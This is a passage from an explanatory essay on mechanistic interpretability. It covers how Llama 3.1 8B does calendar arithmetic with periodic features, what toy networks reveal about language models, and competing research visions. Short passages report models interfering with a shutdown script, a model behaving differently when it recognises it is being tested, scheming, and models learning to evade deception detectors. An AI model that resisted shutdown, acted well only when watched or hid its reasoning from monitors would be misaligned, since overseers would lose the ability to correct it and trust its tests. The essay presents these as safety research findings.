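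Copying in the other direction should make the model answer 14. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high. It never became more likely to answer with a month. The answers that were 100 too high probably arise because the waves are identical for 14 and 114, as they are for 95 and 195 in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

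Two results from this experiment are hard to explain if the model rotates around a circle of months. Sums of 9 and 21 both give September, so they would be at the same point on a circle of twelve months, but the copied activity produced 9 in one case and 21 in the other. The model had also often added correctly on questions it got wrong, but failed to turn the sum into a month. On wrongly answered month questions, such as twenty months after October (month 30, or June), the copied activity produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

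### Steering months with waves from sums

Feucht and colleagues next tested whether the waves used for ordinary numbers also control the answers to calendar questions. They trained probes, simple readouts of a model's activity, to recover the sine and cosine of a + b while the model did ordinary sums. The probes worked reliably for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then changed the activity along the probes' directions while the model answered calendar questions.

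For "four months after March", the sum is 7. Changing the waves for 7 to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. The period-10 wave, for instance, moves from 252 to 216 degrees. Averaged over many questions, such changes worked for months, weekdays and hours, although the probes had been trained only on sums.

The longer periods matter for months because the last digit of the sum doesn't determine the month:

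| Sum | Month | Angle, period 10 | Angle, period 20 | Angle, period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | April | 144° | 72° | 28.8° |
| 14 | February | 144° | 252° | 100.8° |
| 24 | December | 144° | 72° | 172.8° |

The researchers had to make the waves ten times as large as the model's own, and the results still varied between questions. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". They take this to mean that the waves at layer 18 can't fully override what later layers do. Waves that large are also far outside the model's usual range. The experiment shows that these directions can affect the answer, but it's poor evidence of how much the model normally relies on them.

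### What the 28 neurons do

The 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues identified are the ones whose output points most strongly along the directions that carry the answer to an ordinary sum. The researchers chose the cut-off by eye. Applying the same cut-off to the calendar tasks gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were already among the 28. They then switched off either the 28 neurons or every other neuron in the layer:

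| Task, with up to one cycle added | Guessing | Whole model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 8.3% | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 14.3% | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 4.2% | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Ordinary sums | 0.5% | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The paper's figures for the whole model differ slightly between experiments. The 28 neurons account for most of what their layer of about 14,000 neurons contributes to the task. But the model stayed well above chance without them, so other parts must also contribute. The remaining errors on sums mostly involved large numbers, and the researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods.

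The neurons also mattered when the questions were worded differently, but the model answered those less reliably. It got only 19% right when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. The explanation therefore covers a skill that depends heavily on the question's wording.

Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them through a smooth curve similar to ReLU. The small network's neurons couldn't do this, so it had to get its products from attention or from the bend in ReLU. On hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In one neuron with period 5, the first sum responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

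The outputs of neurons with the same period then add together. Each neuron's output has a fixed direction and a size that depends on how strongly the neuron fires, and the combined output points roughly to the angle of the sum. For four hours after 18:00, the combined output of the period-5 neurons points to the angle for 2, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Two neurons with period 2 encode whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just those two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

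### The weekday numbers

Weekdays fit this account less neatly. January is naturally 1, but it isn't clear which number the model uses for each weekday. When the researchers copied activity from weekday questions into sums, the answers consistently came out as though Monday were 5. But steering worked best when they treated Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2.

These two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10 and the following Monday is 12. The researchers steered weekdays using only the periods 2, 5 and 10, and waves with those periods have the same values at 10 as at 0, and at 12 as at 2. Feucht and colleagues call the situation messy and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They settled on both numberings after seeing the results, so the evidence from weekdays is weaker than the evidence from months. Switching off the 28 neurons, a test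 that doesn't depend on the numbering, damaged the weekday answers too.

### What the circles are for

If the model doesn't add on the circles, it may still use them for something else. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the same model at layer 28, near its output. Several of them also worked on the study of Llama's addition. They drew a smooth curve through the average activity for each answer. When they moved the model's activity along this curve, the answer passed through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the answer jumped between days that aren't next to each other. This fits the account of Feucht and colleagues, since layer 28 comes after the layers where the circle for the answer appears.

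In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question how much the weekday circle represents. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved the activity round the circle at layer 2, the output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between. They concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring.

Engels and colleagues reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Later results from Gupta and colleagues conflict with that interpretation. They found the same shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the model's internal activity halfway to the next day changed its predicted hour by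 at most about a minute, while an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

Rotation could still work with seven separate states, since the modular addition network also had only 113 separate points on its circles. But the results make it seem less likely that the model adds by rotating around the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues note that such circles can come from patterns in the training data, so a model may place Monday beside Tuesday because text uses the two words in similar ways. That would also explain why GPT-2 has circles but can't use them to add.

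### What transferred

Llama 3.1 8B adds months with periodic features, as the small network led researchers to expect, but it uses a different algorithm from the one they expected. Each group of neurons does a kind of modular addition, but modulo 2, 5 or 10 rather than 12. The model then converts the sum to a month in a separate step, while the small network gets its remainder directly from the rotation.

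The difference probably comes from what else each network had to learn. A language model needs to add ordinary numbers anyway, so Llama could reuse that method for months, while the small network had no such method to reuse. This also makes a circle weaker evidence of how a language model calculates. A prominent circle in a single-task network was very likely part of the calculation, but a language model may have one for other reasons, and researchers needed interventions to show that the calculation happened elsewhere.

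Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how Llama turns 14 into February. This is also a large gap in the account of its algorithm, because it is the only step that involves the number 12 and the step that fails most often. The later layers might use the month circle to do it, since the answer's circle appears a few layers after the sum.

It is also unclear how general the result is. The researchers studied one model and only questions that count forwards, and they say they can't assume other models work the same way. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication in another model. Mistral 7B's mistakes don't obviously fit the base-10 account. In tests by Engels and colleagues, it got 19 month questions wrong, and 17 of those answers were exactly one month too early, whereas most of GPT-J's wrong answers on ordinary sums were off by multiples of 10. Mistral may use a different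 method, or it may add correctly but count the starting month as the first of the months to add.

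## What one solved network can show about others

Generalizing from the modular addition network to a language model is much harder to justify than generalizing from Llama 3.1 8B to another language model, because the small network differs from language models in size, training data and number of tasks. Whether one solved network supports a conclusion about others also depends on the conclusion and on why researchers picked that network.

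### How much an easy case can prove

An easy example is enough to show that people can recover an algorithm from at least one trained network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite the modular addition work of Nanda and colleagues among their evidence that at least some models learn genuine algorithms, while accepting that some memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. Jaburi had studied small networks himself, working with Wu on the shuffles of five objects.

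The typicality claim, that people can understand networks in general as fully, needs cases that nobody chose for their ease. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an optimist thinks that people could fully explain 90% of trained networks, and a pessimist thinks they could explain 5%. Both expect the very easiest networks to yield, so the optimist gives a 95% chance of success on one of those and the pessimist gives 80%. A reader who starts out undecided between them should then update as follows:

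| Result | Chance according to the optimist | Chance according to the pessimist | Reader's belief in the optimist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an easy network | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Failure on an easy network | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on a network picked at random | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Failure on a network picked at random | 10% | 95% | 10% |

Success on an easy network is weak evidence that networks can be fully understood, because both optimists and skeptics expected it. Failure on the same network would be much stronger evidence against full understanding.

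Real failures to explain a network are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because they may reflect the analysts' tools. The network that multiplied modulo 113 seemed to use every frequency until Nguyen reordered the numbers. Someone may still explain ARC's 432-parameter network. Later work can overturn such failures, but not a success that someone has checked on every input.

For some conclusions, an easy case is better evidence than a hard one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review co-written with Nanda, Casper and many others, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) use modular addition to argue that researchers need reverse-engineering. They write that people might add with simple carries, but the network learned a method based on waves that researchers understood only in retrospect. If a network can surprise people on a task that a programmer can solve in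 one line of code, it's reasonable to expect more surprises on tasks that nobody knows how to program. This argument supports the need for reverse-engineering but leaves open whether it will succeed on those harder tasks.

The same review has a section on "streetlight interpretability", a term Casper had used. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have deliberately studied tasks that are simple to define and analyse, and that this gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. They add that attempts to interpret arbitrary parts of networks have gone less well.

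Researchers studying a language model choose the model, then choose one of its many behaviours and decide which prompts count as examples of it. The modular addition network required only the first choice, because its whole behaviour was one addition table. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence from Miller and co-authors that the second choice matters, because a circuit found for a chosen task can match the model's average performance on that task and still be a poor account of what the model does on individual prompts.

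### The fruit fly comparison

Pearce and colleagues compared small modular addition networks to fruit flies, and Sharkey and colleagues develop the comparison. Biologists study a few species in great depth, check one another's results on them, and apply the tools and hypotheses to other species. Sharkey and colleagues say that interpretability researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent of the fruit fly. They think an ideal one would be open, cheap, representative of many systems and easy to retrain from public data, with several copies trained from different random starts. They say a modular addition transformer meets only some of these criteria. It is cheap, and several groups have retrained it many times, so representativeness is the criterion it most plausibly fails.

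Flies are useful for studying humans because both inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. Neural networks have no common ancestor, so any reason to expect shared features must come from a similar design, training method or task. The evidence so far is mixed. Language models also represent numbers with waves, but Llama's waves have decimal periods, and it doesn't add months on a twelve-step cycle, as the small network would suggest. The small network was a good source of hypotheses about language models, but researchers had to test each one again in the larger model.

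Language models also have redundant parts, which the modular addition network mostly lacks. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", some of GPT-2 Small's attention heads copy "Mary" into the prediction. If researchers suppress one of those heads, backup heads in later layers often take over the copying.

Queloz and Beckmann report an experiment in which Chen and co-authors searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task by itself, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. If the model had a single mechanism for the task, the searches should have kept finding it. Across twenty searches, the researchers instead found several sets with little overlap, each able to perform the task.

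Queloz and Beckmann cite modular addition as a well-understood circuit. They count a general, reliable circuit as a reason to trust a model on new cases, provided the model actually uses the circuit and the circuit controls the answer. The trained modular addition network had no other method left, but in a language model, other mechanisms running alongside a sound circuit can override it. Explaining one mechanism in GPT-2 is therefore limited evidence about the rest of that network.

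Sharkey and colleagues also see a risk in relying on such organisms. They cite the modular addition work as an example of research on toy models, which could favor methods that fail in settings that matter for safety. They recommend pursuing scientific and engineering goals in parallel.

### The case for understanding networks completely

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). His reasons concern how that understanding would be useful, and he does not mention modular addition.

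We often can't tell what a model is doing from its behaviour alone, for example whether it is scheming (behaving well only to hide other aims). Gao compares testing from the outside to debugging a program by printing out values, where each experiment reveals little and the overall picture can mislead. Knowing the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

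His other reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, so a safety method that works now may stop working. Researchers have a better chance of predicting when it will fail if they know why it works.

Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. Researchers can replace a model's activity with the activity their explanation predicts, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so they use weaker tests and tighten them over time. By this kind of measure, the modular addition analysis is still an unusually good result.

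Several readers objected. One argued that no person could fully understand a large model, because reality is very detailed and the model absorbs much of that detail. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the model overturns the answer. This reader had once hoped that reasonable arguments short of proof would be enough, but had become less optimistic because models compensate when researchers remove parts, and contain components that work against the task. Researchers could rule out hidden structure in the modular addition network by checking every input, so their success doesn't answer this objection.

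Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether an explanation might hold only for a region of the possible inputs, so that many local explanations could cover every input without adding up to a global one. On modular addition, a single formula works for the whole table. The studies of Claude's arithmetic look more like a collection of local explanations, since each graph explains one prompt.

A third reader defended Gao's goal by pointing to a weakness in the alternatives. If developers train a model against a warning signal, such as a detector for deceptive thoughts, the model may learn to hide what triggers it. This reader thought deeper understanding might hold up better because developers could find and correct the cause of a problem.

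### The case for a narrower aim

Nanda, who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, he called it one useful tool among several. The interview's summary describes the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Wiblin goes further in his introduction, calling the most ambitious vision "probably dead".

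Nanda's reasons are mostly practical. He does not expect any single method to guarantee that a model is safe, but he thinks even a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would be very helpful. Wiblin suggested that understanding most of a model might not reassure anyone, because the deception could be in the 10% or 1% that nobody understands. Nanda's answer is to layer several imperfect safeguards.

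He also argued that simple methods often suffice. Some models had interfered with a script that would shut them down while they were working through maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. His team did not need to look inside the network to investigate this. They first read the models' written reasoning and found that the models thought the user wanted the problems finished. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference disappeared.

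In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering after disappointing progress in the field, including its own. The obstacles it named include superposition across layers, self-repair, and models' growing use of long reasoning and outside tools. All of these come from large models, and the modular addition network has hardly any of them.

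Its main example is a safety audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests. The researchers suspected that the model had recognised the tests, so they found a direction in its activity associated with being tested and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than directions from sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years. The researchers had a very incomplete account of what was happening inside the model, but the intervention still corrected a misleading test.

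Google DeepMind's team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several, without claiming that it is impossible or that others should stop. The team wants researchers to judge it by its results on useful tasks. Gao disagrees, and judges explanations mainly by how faithfully they match the model. The modular addition analysis does very well on his measure, but it solved no practical safety problem and wasn't presented as solving one. On either measure, it is poor evidence about what the same effort would achieve on a language model.

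### How much an explanation has to cover

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2023, raised the question of how much of a model's performance an explanation has to account for, which recent papers still address. The sceptical side argued that the field's explanations covered too little to be useful and that nobody had set a sensible target.

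The participants discussed two examples from language models. The first was induction heads, which copy from earlier text. The participants thought that replacing these heads with code that does only this copying would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of what the heads contribute. The second was a head in GPT-2 Small that makes the model less likely to repeat a word it would otherwise copy. A broad description of this head recovered 77% of its contribution, and a more specific one recovered 30% to 40%.

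The sceptic wanted explanations to account for something like 99% of a model's performance. GPT-2 Small gets most of the way from a crude baseline to GPT-4's score on ordinary text, because much of that score comes from basic grammar and common phrases. An explanation could therefore account for most of GPT-4's score without covering anything GPT-4 can do that GPT-2 Small cannot. The sceptic roughly estimated that an explanation that accounted for less than 98% would capture only GPT-3.5's level of performance.

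The other side thought that 99% was unrealistic, because models probably consist of many dull heuristics that interact in messy ways. They also argued that GPT-4's advantage lies in a few crucial places, so explaining those places well would be worth more than you'd expect from the overall percentage. Replacing a part of a model also disturbs the rest, which makes explanations look worse than they are.

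This argument hardly applies to the modular addition network. Addition accounts for all of the network's performance, and the explanation covers practically all of it. No large share of that performance is easy enough for a weak explanation to account for.

One reply to the sceptic was that most of the mess might come from superposition, which researchers might find a way to remove. The sceptic accepted that this was coherent but said it needed its own argument, since poor results so far don't support it. The modular addition network gives the reply limited support. It had little or no superposition, and people could explain it almost completely, but it is no evidence that anyone can remove superposition from a model that depends on it.

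Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify an assumption that both sides need to settle, which they call Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important about how a suitable kind of intelligence behaves, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The opposite possibility is that models rely on "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but which no explanation could make clear to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak form a "load-bearing question" for the field but offer no argument that it is true. They think that if someone disproved it, researchers should consider working on something else.

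Modular addition gives only slight support to Explanatory Optimism. The network's method surprised people, but it used only familiar mathematics, and alien concepts would be more likely where human mathematics has little to offer. Failed attempts to explain a network are also less likely to be published, so we would expect the literature to be full of understandable networks even if Explanatory Optimism were false.

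### Changing the network instead of the task

Critics complain that researchers choose easy tasks. Some researchers now work on the hard task of modeling ordinary text and try to make the network easier to interpret.

Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI do this with weight-sparse transformers. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel of its input. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections and an analyst has fewer routes to trace.

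Gao compares the sparse models' circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. He reports that behaviours of roughly similar complexity in the sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand the result in a day. The team's test was also slightly stricter, because it set everything outside the circuit to its average over all the training text, whereas the earlier work averaged over examples of the task.

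The approach requires the team to train a new model from scratch, and Gao concedes that it can't itself scale to the most capable models. The typicality problem also arises within a single network, because the small circuits cover behaviours that the researchers picked. Neurons or connections chosen at random from the whole model are generally much less interpretable, so the size of the best circuits doesn't measure how much of the model people understand.

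Sharkey and colleagues write that many earlier models trained to have readable activity performed worse than ordinary models, and that superposition often returned. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that such training will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

Weight decay also made the modular addition network easier to read, with no trade-off, because the readable network was also the one that answered correctly. A language model trained to be readable may work differently from an ordinary one, so an explanation of it may not apply to the models people use. Gao acknowledges that working on new models makes comparison harder, though he thinks his team could extend the method to explain parts of existing ones. He hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1, an early language model, would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. This version of the transfer claim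 doesn't require small networks to be typical of large ones.

### Splitting up a language model's weights

Other researchers leave the trained model unchanged and change the units they divide it into. Sparse autoencoders divide a model's activity into features, but this can lose a good deal of the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers passed GPT-4's activity through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

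Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the network's weights rather than its activity, because the weights perform the computation that produces the activity. They split each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, each of which detects one direction in the incoming activity and writes one direction in the output. A weight matrix can have more of these pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations that overlap in superposition.

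They then train the pieces to meet several conditions at once:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- On any given token, the model needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing the unneeded pieces, in any combination, leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged.

The last condition is stricter than it looks. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel, removing both changes nothing, so a looser test would call both unnecessary. But removing only one changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as necessary. There are far too many combinations of pieces to test them all, so the researchers sample some at random and use an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

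They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a broad collection of text. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and on average the model needed 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each token. To measure how much of the model these pieces capture, they compared its loss with the loss that the original model had reached at earlier points in its training:

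| Version of the model | Loss on new text | Share of the original training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces removed partly, at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unneeded pieces removed completely | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| The same, with a stricter cut-off for "needed" | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The share of training is close to the measure the sceptic in the 2023 dialogue asked for. It is much harsher than the loss, because a model improves most early in training and makes only small gains after that. A version of the model that keeps only the needed pieces predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training.

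Bushnaq and colleagues note that the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 10% while replacing only one layer, whereas their figures of 8% to 27% cover the whole model. They add that such comparisons assume both models used their training about equally efficiently. When each method used its usual training goal, their pieces balanced accuracy and simplicity better than methods that replace the MLPs with sparse features, but they had no clear advantage when all the methods had the same goals.

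After the optimiser had searched for damaging removals for 20 steps, the KL divergence between the reduced model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where zero means they agree exactly. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness to such searches would not necessarily be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as clearly not robust at that level.

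The modular addition network performed better after the analysts removed everything outside their explanation, whereas this language model performs worse without the pieces the method marks as unneeded. The method also relies on a second neural network to predict which pieces the model needs at each token, and that network is unexplained.

The decomposition covers every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to and from the model's internal activity. This partly answers the complaint about selection, because the researchers did not have to pick a behaviour before dividing the model up. But a list of pieces is only the start of an explanation, and to describe whole computations Bushnaq and colleagues chose particular behaviours, such as predicting a possessive pronoun of the right gender and closing a bracket. They also edited some weights by hand, which changed how the model predicts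 emotions as they had intended.
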